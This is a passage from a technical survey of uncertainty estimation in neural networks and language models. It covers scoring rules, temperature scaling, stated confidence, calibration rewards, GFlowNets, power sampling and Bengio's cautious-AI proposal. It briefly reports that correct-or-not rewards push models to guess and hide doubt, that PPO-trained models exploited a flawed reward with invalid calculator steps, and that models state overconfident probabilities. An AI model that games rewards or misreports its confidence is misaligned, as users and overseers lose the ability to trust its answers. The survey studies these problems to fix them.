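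Freezing weights also limits what uncertainty the samples can represent. They capture only the uncertainty about the chosen layer's weights that remains after fine-tuning, assuming the rest of the model is correct. If a model learned a false claim in pretraining and stores it in the frozen layers, all ten versions may repeat it with confidence, and their agreement would look like low epistemic uncertainty.

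It is also unclear what users would gain from sampling weights when a model writes freely. A question may have many good answers, so a model can be unsure which words come next even when it lacks no knowledge. Sommer and Rügamer expect more benefit in tasks where a language model chooses from a fixed list, such as sorting patients by urgency. Averaging the model's predictions over the sampled weights then gives a probability for each option, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patients.

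## The case for computing uncertainty directly, without sampling

Averaging the forecasts of hundreds of sampled networks produces a single probability for each possible answer. Advocates of direct computation would train one network to output that probability, so a new input takes one run instead of hundreds. Users can judge the network by comparing its probabilities with actual outcomes, without checking whether a Markov chain has converged.

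### What training on the log score can achieve

The labels used to train a network normally record outcomes, such as whether a scan showed a tumour, rather than probabilities. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 1,000 scans, 700 of which show a tumour. It must then give them all the same probability of a tumour. Because the log score is strictly proper, its average over these scans is lowest, at 0.61, when that probability is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the output towards 0.7, although no label contains that number.

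The same argument covers lack of knowledge, provided that the training examples include it. Imagine a network that trains on millions of coins, whose long-run frequencies of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It sees one toss of each coin and has to predict the next. After a head, the next toss is also heads for two-thirds of the coins, so the log score is lowest when the network outputs 2/3. This is the posterior predictive for the single coin toss discussed earlier, and the network computes it without drawing any samples. (Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma trained generic networks that behaved in a similar way.)

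The argument holds only if the network has enough capacity and data, and the test cases resemble the training cases. A network with too little capacity to tell wet days from dry ones can only learn the average chance of rain, which is calibrated but not sharp. With too little data, the observed frequencies can be far from the true ones. If 70% of scans show a tumour, there is a 12% chance that exactly nine in a sample of ten will, and predicting 90% would then give the best log score on that sample.

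Large networks can also memorise their training scans. A network that can tell all 1,000 scans apart can give each one a probability close to its label, which brings the average log score near zero, far below the 0.61 it would get by giving each scan the calibrated probability of 0.7. Continued training then makes the network overconfident on new scans. Engineers use held-out examples to detect this, and can also use them to correct the probabilities after training.

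### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues studied in 2017, leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its output probabilities with a single number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, write the new probability of answer $i$ as

$$\tilde{p}_i \propto p_i^{\,\beta}$$

and choose the $\beta$ that gives the best log score. This is equivalent to dividing the network's scores by a temperature of $1/\beta$ before the softmax. The cold posterior experiments used the same operation on the probabilities of weights instead of answers.

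Suppose a classifier with two answers gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 held-out images but is right on only 800. The best value of $\beta$ is about 0.63. Raising 0.9 and 0.1 to this power gives 0.936 and 0.234, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.80 and 0.20. The same $\beta$ turns 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.60 into 0.56.

Temperature scaling takes almost no computation and often works well on familiar data. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The expected calibration error fell from 3.48 to 1.34 percentage points.

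But temperature scaling hardly helps separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones. With two possible answers, it never changes how images rank by confidence, and with more answers it usually changes the ranking only a little. Wieczorek and colleagues also measured the share of images a network could classify, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded 1%. The share was 23.7% before temperature scaling and 23.5% after.

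### Confidence stated in words

The probability a language model assigns to a string of tokens is an imperfect measure of its confidence in an answer, because it depends on the wording as well as the content. A simple alternative is to ask the model how confident it is.

Tian and colleagues compared this with sampling. They gave trivia questions, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions to five language models of the time. For the sampling method, they drew ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. For the direct method, the model stated a probability along with its answer. GPT-4 had these calibration errors:

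| Questions | Share of ten samples | One stated probability | Four guesses, each with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling on all three sets, although it took one response instead of ten. A likely explanation is that these models had trained on human feedback, which rewards putting most of the probability on the preferred answer, so the samples agree with one another more often than they are right. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, since doubling the number of samples made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5. Claude 1, however, did worse on the science questions with a stated probability (0.265) than with samples (0.216).

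Newer models' Brier scores vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence.

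The volunteer scored nearly the same as the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview knew more answers, but the volunteer was better at recognising which ones they knew. Gemini got 82.7% of the answers right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's actual confidence improved on a constant forecast by 0.103, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. This comparison includes only one volunteer.

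*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested later models and found that when GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged about 98% but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence rose strongly with accuracy but did not fall enough as questions became harder. Models without a reasoning stage stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

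*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that these errors are unsurprising, because a language model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. This is a good criticism of models that never received feedback on their stated confidence, but training can provide it.

### Rewards for stating the right confidence

Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct therefore has expected reward $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so training gives it no incentive to report doubt. This reward also favours even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct, which earns 0.01 on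 average, over "I don't know", which earns nothing.

This reward also distorts the probabilities from which the model draws its answers. Suppose that A is correct with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and that the model answers A with probability $a$. The expected reward is

$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

which is highest at $a = 1$. As *SanSi* (2026) puts it, such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

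Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term for the stated confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Averaging over the two outcomes and using the earlier decomposition of the Brier score gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best answer is still the one most likely to be correct. In the example, answering A with confidence 0.7 earns 0.49, answering A with confidence 1 earns 0.40, and answering B with confidence 0.3 earns 0.09.

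Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model with a 70% chance of being right would earn −0.21 on average by honestly reporting a confidence of 0.7, but 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the log score causes a similar problem, even though the log score is also strictly proper. A model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average by giving that answer and reporting its confidence honestly, but 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because the penalty for uncertainty outweighs the reward for being right.

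*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by considering users who accept different amounts of risk. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence $q$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If the user acts, a correct answer scores $2(1-t)$ and a wrong one scores $-2t$. An ignored answer scores 0, so acting breaks even when the chance of being right is $t$. Averaging these scores over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is $R$.

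*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, notes that the formula gives correct and wrong answers the same reward, 0, when the stated confidence is zero. This overlap may make training unstable. Multiplying the Brier term by 1/3 removes the overlap, since every correct answer then gets a reward of at least 2/3. The best confidence to state is still $p$.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

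| Method | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct-or-not reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate network to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

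The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the reasoning about uncertainty that the model also learned to write. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without any analysis.

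Despite its low calibration error of 0.03, the model had learned much less about which answers were right than about how often it was right overall. Its Brier score on familiar questions was 0.21, where lower is better, and stating 62.1% every time would have scored 0.235. It is unclear what this improvement reflects, because a model could do fairly well just by recognising types of question that it often gets wrong.

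Reinforcement learning is not always necessary. When the options form a fixed list and the correct one is known, a program can apply a proper scoring rule to all the probabilities at once. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows how closely the two approaches are related. Suppose the program draws option $a$ with the network's probability $p_a$ and gives it a reward of $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. The expected training step is then

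$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

On average, the random draws push the network in the same direction as direct training on the Brier score, but they add noise. The noise may do little harm in practice. In three pairs of training runs, *SanSi* reports calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 for reinforcement learning and 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy.

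### Passing means and variances through the layers

Direct computation can also be Bayesian. Variance propagation keeps a distribution over the weights but replaces the many sampled networks with one pass that computes a mean and a variance for every unit. Wieczorek and colleagues start from a training method that learns a bell curve for each weight. Setting every weight to its mean gives an ordinary network, which ignores the variances. Their method uses them as follows:

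1. In a linear layer, each input is multiplied by a weight. If the input has mean $\mu_x$ and variance $s_x$, the weight has mean $\mu_w$ and variance $s_w$, and the two are independent, then the product has mean $\mu_w\mu_x$ and variance $(s_w + \mu_w^2)\,s_x + s_w\,\mu_x^2$. The program adds up the means and the variances of all the products that feed into a unit.
2. At a non-linear step, the program treats the unit's input as a bell curve and uses exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output.
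3. Normalisation layers divide the activations by their spread. The program uses the expected spread, which includes the variance that has built up so far.
4. Before certain layers, the program multiplies the variance by a factor fitted to held-out data, because small errors accumulate with depth.
5. At the end, the program draws samples from the bell curves for the final scores and averages the softmax probabilities.

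The last step means that the method isn't entirely free of sampling, but repeating one softmax is far cheaper than repeating the whole network.

Exact formulas matter at the non-linear steps. If a unit's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing negative values with zero gives an average output of 0.40, while the ordinary network with mean weights would output 0. An earlier method approximated each non-linear step by a straight line, so its means matched the ordinary network's until the final layer.

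On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the results were:

| Method | Relative time | Calibration error (percentage points) | Pictures answered at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 0.9 | 4.64 | 52.8% |
| Mean weights with temperature scaling | 0.9 | 2.80 | 51.9% |
| Average of four sampled networks | 4.0 | 1.99 | 56.0% |
| Variance propagation | 2.6 | 1.91 | 56.9% |

Here the variances provided information that temperature scaling could not recover. On ImageNet, though, variance propagation raised the share of images answered at 1% error only from 23.7% to 23.8%. Its calibration error there was slightly worse than temperature scaling's (1.40 against 1.34). Four sampled networks were better calibrated than variance propagation on one of the tests with questions about pictures (2.06 against 3.69).

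Four samples is also a weak baseline, since the Markov chain experiments averaged hundreds. The method ignores correlations between units, and Wieczorek and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs and text generation to future work. Like sampling, the method approximates an average over the posterior, so computing that average faster won't help if the posterior is wrong.

Other methods compute uncertainty in a single pass, without a distribution over the weights. *Lévy Attention* (Chatzis and Papadoulas, 2026) modifies the attention layer, the part of a network that determines which observations are relevant to a query. For medical records and other irregular time series, the modified layer measures how much relevant evidence it found and how much the relevant observations disagree. On two datasets, this disagreement ranked predictions by error better than 20 runs with test-time dropout did, in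 every repetition. Replacing the usual attention layer with the modified one reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%.

### The matching sampling principle

Variance propagation uses a network's structure to avoid random trials. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) called this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

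The principle concerns a network's average output over random inputs, whereas the posterior predictive is an average over weights. The usual way to estimate either is to average the results of many random trials. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every network architecture, some algorithm can match this accuracy in about the same time by deducing the average from the weights. The algorithm may use an "explanation" of the particular network that is roughly no longer than the list of weights. The explanation can be in a formal language that no human would understand.

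ARC's example shows why structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so finding a catastrophic output by brute sampling would take around $10^{18}$ trials. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

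A deductive algorithm also uses evidence differently from a sampler. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, a sampler estimates its average output as 1. A deductive algorithm that has found no structural reason for those outputs, and would otherwise estimate an average of 0, may revise its estimate only for those 100 inputs and keep an average of 0 for the rest. ARC argues that a network that always outputs 1 must have some structure that makes it do so, and that a good explanation would identify that structure.

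ARC conjectures only that direct computation can match sampling, because some behaviour may have no useful structure. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random values, an algorithm has to look them up, much as a sampler does. ARC expects larger gains for trained networks, which have a lot of structure. An explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it, so ARC also proposes a version of the conjecture in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training.

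In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that an algorithm can estimate the average output of simple layered networks with random weights faster than sampling can. Their algorithm passes cumulants from layer to layer. These are means, variances and covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. For a network with a fixed number of layers, each $n$ units wide, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. The new algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the target error is small enough.

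In tests on networks 256 units wide, the algorithm needed roughly 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times fewer with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The gains were larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%, whereas that many samples would probably not include a single such event.

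This is good evidence that sampling is not always the best way to compute an average, but the method is far from a general replacement for sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has optimised it. More importantly, the algorithm relies on random weights, and useful networks have trained weights. ARC has reported only partial progress on networks with one trained layer. Even a complete solution would apply to a specified distribution of inputs, and the inputs a network receives in use may come from a different one.

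### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to direct computation is that training does not teach a network to be uncertain about inputs unlike any it has seen. For example, a classifier with one input $x$ might give answer A a score of $2x$ and answer B a score of 0. If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, its probabilities for A there range from 0.12 to 0.88 and may be perfectly calibrated. At $x = 5$ it gives A a probability of 0.99995. The log score never penalised this confidence because there were no training examples in that region.

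Grefsrud and colleagues show that the problem is partly one of principle. Estimates that equal the observed frequency are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions, but they are far too confident when data are scarce, as after a single coin toss. A prior reduces this overconfidence but introduces some bias. Caution about unfamiliar inputs must therefore come from something other than the observed frequencies, and Bayesians can argue that their prior provides it.

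Their experiments give less support to the Bayesian side. An ensemble of networks and test-time dropout, which both average over several versions of a network, were among the deep learning methods that did not reliably become more uncertain far from the data. Grefsrud and her co-authors did not test Markov chains over the weights. The Llama 3 experiment had more encouraging results but did not compare them with those of ten ordinary copies. Sampling may therefore help with unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence doesn't show that it solves the problem.

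Training for calibration partly carries over to new tasks. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the Brier term cut the calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.46 to 0.21, while the ordinary reward left the error higher than before training. But 0.21 is still a large error, and the model also gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so their probabilities added up to more than 1.

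Open research problems are a harder test, since their answers can't be in any model's training data. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. After they removed conjectures with flawed statements or existing solutions, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

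The stated probabilities were still informative. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could use the ranking to choose where to start. The model picked the problems itself, which favours those whose difficulty it underestimated. It might be less overconfident about someone else's list.

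Temperature scaling could not fix these forecasts, because all of them were at least 50% and, with two possible outcomes, the method never moves a probability across 50%. A correction that also shifted the log-odds could lower the average to 10%, but fitting it would require a record of successes and failures on similar conjectures.

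## The case for training a network to be the sampler

A network that outputs probabilities directly needs a list of possible answers to attach them to, and nobody can list every possible proof, molecule or paragraph of reasoning. Advocates of trained samplers therefore keep the random draws but move most of the computation into training. A learned policy builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random, and training adjusts its probabilities until finished answers appear as often as they would under a chosen target distribution. This is a form of amortised inference, because one long training run replaces the Markov chain that each new input would otherwise need.

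### Generative flow networks

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, for instance by adding tokens to a text, and learns to produce each finished object $z$ with a probability proportional to a positive reward $R(z)$:

$$q(z) = \frac{R(z)}{\sum_{z'} R(z')}$$

An object with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1.

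Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, explain why this is useful to chemists. By one estimate, there are $10^{60}$ feasible small molecules. Programs that search for drugs often score a molecule by how strongly it is predicted to bind to a target protein, but the score is noisy and ignores toxicity. The highest-scoring molecule may be useless or harmful, so a laboratory is better off testing a varied set of high-scoring molecules.

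The sum over all objects is as impossible to compute as the normalising constant in Bayes' rule. Training avoids it by comparing two objects at a time. Suppose a network has written "A" and can either stop there or add "B" and then stop. If "A" has a reward of 3 and "AB" a reward of 1, the proportions are right when

$$R(\text{A})\; q(\text{B} \mid \text{A})\; q(\text{stop} \mid \text{AB}) = R(\text{AB})\; q(\text{stop} \mid \text{A})$$

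A network that stops after "A" with probability 0.75 satisfies this, since $3 \times 0.25 \times 1 = 1 \times 0.75$. The training loss is the squared log ratio of the two sides, added up over all pairs of possible stopping points in a text. As in detailed balance, the unknown sum cancels.

If the network is flexible enough, the loss can be zero for every text at once. The training texts can therefore come from any source that covers all the possibilities, and can include good texts that the network would rarely generate. This helps with a basic weakness of learned samplers, which is that they get no feedback about regions they never visit.

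Jain and colleagues point out that a Markov chain can take exponentially longer to sample all the modes of a distribution when those modes are small and far apart. A GFlowNet builds each object from scratch, so it doesn't have to cross the improbable region between two modes. But it lacks the convergence theorem, which says that a Markov chain gets closer to its target distribution the longer it runs. Drawing more samples from a badly trained network only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

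### Posterior sampling in language models

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, used GFlowNet training to turn language models into posterior samplers. They began with a task whose target distribution is known exactly, asking GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform. GFlowNet training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions, from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

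Training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward, made the model produce valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. Every valid number earned the same reward, so nothing pushed the model towards the ones it rarely produced.

Most useful targets are harder to sample from. Take a story that begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A language model writes from left to right, so it may continue the opening in a way that doesn't fit the ending. The missing middle $Z$ has a posterior given the beginning $X$ and the end $Y$:

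$$p(Z \mid X, Y) \propto p(XZY)$$

For any proposed middle $Z$, such as "She ate a mouse", the model can compute $p(XZY)$ by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens. Sampling middles in proportion to $p(XZY)$ is hard, so the researchers trained a copy of the model to do it, using $p(XZY)$ as the reward.

The same formula applies to reasoning. If $X$ is a question and $Y$ its answer, $Z$ is a chain of thought from $X$ to $Y$. After training on questions with known answers, the network samples several chains for a new question, and the language model completes each with an answer. Averaging over the chains approximates a posterior predictive, with chains of thought in place of sampled weights.

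In one test, the model had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that could handle only two at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked demonstrations, all with three or four numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
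| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found sequences that earned a high reward but were not valid uses of the calculator. The reward was the model's own probability for the text, which is a flawed measure of good reasoning. A policy that maximises a flawed reward can end up producing only outputs that the reward scores too highly, while one that samples in proportion to the reward also keeps producing other candidates.

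The advantage shrank with more labelled data. On a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, GFlowNet training beat supervised fine-tuning by 71.4% to 64.3% with 10 labelled examples, but lost by 87.7% to 89.7% with 50.

Only the random-number task compared the draws with a known target. The other tasks measured accuracy, so they don't show that chains of thought appeared in the right proportions. Hu and colleagues state that their method "improves inference but not the knowledge" in the model, and that it does not address hallucination or miscalibration. If the original model gives a false claim a high probability, a sampler that accurately reproduces the model's probabilities will repeat the claim often.

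### Reward maximisation and the penalty that limits it

Ordinary reinforcement learning removes randomness from a policy even when the reward is accurate. In the earlier example of two answers that are right 70% and 30% of the time, a policy that earns one point per correct answer does best by always giving the first.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

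$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

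$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The remaining sum is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The optimal policy is random, but how random depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which are also their chances of being right and their rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are $0.6\,e^{6} \approx 242$ and $0.4\,e^{4} \approx 22$, so the trained model gives the first answer about 92% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ the figure is 65%, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches 100%, even though the evidence about the two answers hasn't changed.

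The formula also shows why a penalty would not have corrected the skew in the random integers. If all valid numbers earn the same reward, $\pi^*$ is the reference distribution restricted to those numbers, so it is just as skewed as before.

The penalised optimum $\pi^*$ is a posterior, though, if the reference model serves as the prior, the reward is the log-probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and $\beta = 1$. It is then proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. In the factory example, the engineer's prior of 0.5 and the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.9 for a fault. Halving $\beta$ squares the likelihoods and raises this to about 0.99. Reinforcement learning can therefore train a posterior sampler if the designer chooses the reward and the penalty for that purpose. Hu and colleagues note that, for text, their GFlowNet loss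 is equivalent to an existing reinforcement learning objective with an entropy bonus, which is a reward for staying random.

### Power sampling

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a language model, making it choose more often the lines of reasoning that it already considered likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested whether sharpening alone could produce similar gains. Their target is the power distribution, which raises the model's probability $p(x)$ for each complete text $x$ to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales:

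$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}$$

Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL to sample single sentences from a target distribution of this kind. *Proof Flow* (2024) explains that such training replaces Monte Carlo sampling at run time. Karan and Du instead leave the model unchanged and run a Markov chain for each question.

Sampling at a low temperature, the usual way to make a language model less random, differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, not those of whole texts. Suppose a model can produce one text that starts with "A", with probability 0.4, and three that start with "B", with probability 0.2 each. For $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution squares the probability of each text. This gives the two openings weights of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so 57% of samples start with "A". Low-temperature sampling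 squares the probabilities of the first token, 0.4 and 0.6, so only 31% of samples start with "A".

The algorithm is Metropolis–Hastings applied to text. According to Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$, blocks of 192 tokens and a maximum length of 3,072 tokens. The steps are as follows:

1. The model writes the next block at a low temperature.
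2. The program picks a random position in everything written so far.
3. The model keeps the text before that position and rewrites the rest, up to the end of the current block.
4. The program accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with $p(x)^4$ as the target.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the model moves on to the next block.

On three small models, power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and sometimes beat it on programming and general questions. The reinforcement learning had focused on mathematics, so the other subjects were outside its training. Power sampling also produced more varied samples, and it did much better than reinforcement learning when each method could make many attempts at a problem.

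These results suggest that the models already gave good reasoning a fairly high probability, but they don't show the same for the much larger models of 2026. Sampling this way also takes a lot of computation at run time. Rewriting a full-length answer takes about 123,000 tokens, or 40 times the answer's length, according to the formula that Guo and colleagues derive.

Much of that effort goes into rewriting details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the example of a proof whose strategy is chosen near the beginning. If the choice comes at token 30 of 3,000, a random cut goes back that far only 1% of the time, so the chain rarely tries another strategy. Their method makes cuts more likely where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen sharply. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the mixing time then depends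 on the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens. In most of their tests, the method beat drawing several independent answers with the same token budget and keeping the best.

Two other approaches are faster but less exact. *Scalable Power Sampling*, by Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, replaces the Markov chain with estimates of how promising each candidate token's continuations are, and uses them to adjust low-temperature sampling. This cut the waiting time by more than a factor of ten while matching or beating reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skip blocks where the model was nearly certain of every token, which made sampling up to 12.6 times faster than the original method.

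The version by Guo and colleagues also leaves out a factor that the acceptance rule needs when some cuts are more likely than others. One variant drifted towards texts with a higher probability than samples from the target would have, and the researchers link this drift to its better accuracy. Correct answers are therefore poor evidence that a power sampler samples from its target. Zhou and colleagues keep the factor, which leaves the target unchanged.

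### Faithful samples from a sharpened target

Even a perfect power sampler can give a misleading picture of uncertainty. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and is calibrated, so the first is right 60% of the time. With $\alpha = 4$, the first answer's share becomes

$$\frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4 + 0.4^4} = \frac{0.1296}{0.1552} \approx 0.84$$

A user who ran the sampler many times and counted the answers would give the first an 84% chance of being right. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.295, compared with 0.24 for the original 60% and 0.25 for always saying 50%. But the sharpened sampler is better for someone who wants a single answer, since one draw is right 57% of the time rather than 52%.

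This is the same operation as temperature scaling, except that nobody chose the exponent to improve calibration. Sharpening could help if the original model were underconfident, but in general there is no reason to expect an $\alpha$ that works well on a mathematics test to also make the frequencies match reality.

The calculation also assumes that each answer corresponds to a single text. If the model can reach the first answer by six chains of thought, each with probability 0.1, and the second by one chain with probability 0.4, their weights after sharpening are $6 \times 0.1^4 = 0.0006$ and $0.4^4 = 0.0256$. The sampler now gives the second answer 98% of the time, although the original model gave the first 60% of the time. An adjustment based only on these final shares can't undo the distortion, because the distortion depends on how many chains lead to each answer.

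A language model is trained to match the frequency of text, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ (2026) puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Sharpening makes the model produce typical text more often, which helps to the extent that typical reasoning is also sound.

### Bengio's argument from posteriors to safety

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who worked on GFlowNets, wants an AI whose target distribution is over theories of the world. He notes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that many theories can fit the same data. Ordinary training tends to settle on one of them, so the AI may be confidently wrong about whether an action is dangerous. A Bayesian system would instead keep every plausible theory, weighted by its posterior probability, and reject an action if any of them predicted serious harm.

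This rule is stricter than averaging. Suppose two theories with a combined posterior probability of 95% each give a 0.1% chance of harm, while a third, with 5%, gives a 50% chance. The average is about 2.6%, which might be acceptable, but the cautious rule uses 50%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) develops this idea by deriving upper bounds on the true probability of harm. With enough computation, a system could in principle estimate these bounds from its posterior. The simplest bound is the highest probability of harm given by any theory on a committee, and it holds if the committee includes the correct theory.

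Bengio favours a trained sampler over Markov chain Monte Carlo because a network can exploit regularities across an enormous number of theories. The most dangerous error for such a sampler is a missing mode, a plausible theory to which the network gives almost no probability. A theory with a true posterior probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 faithful draws. If the network wrongly gives it 0.01%, that chance rises to 99%, and the omission can't be detected from the draws. Bengio proposes searching for theories with a second, more exploratory sampler and making sure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that humans had missed too.

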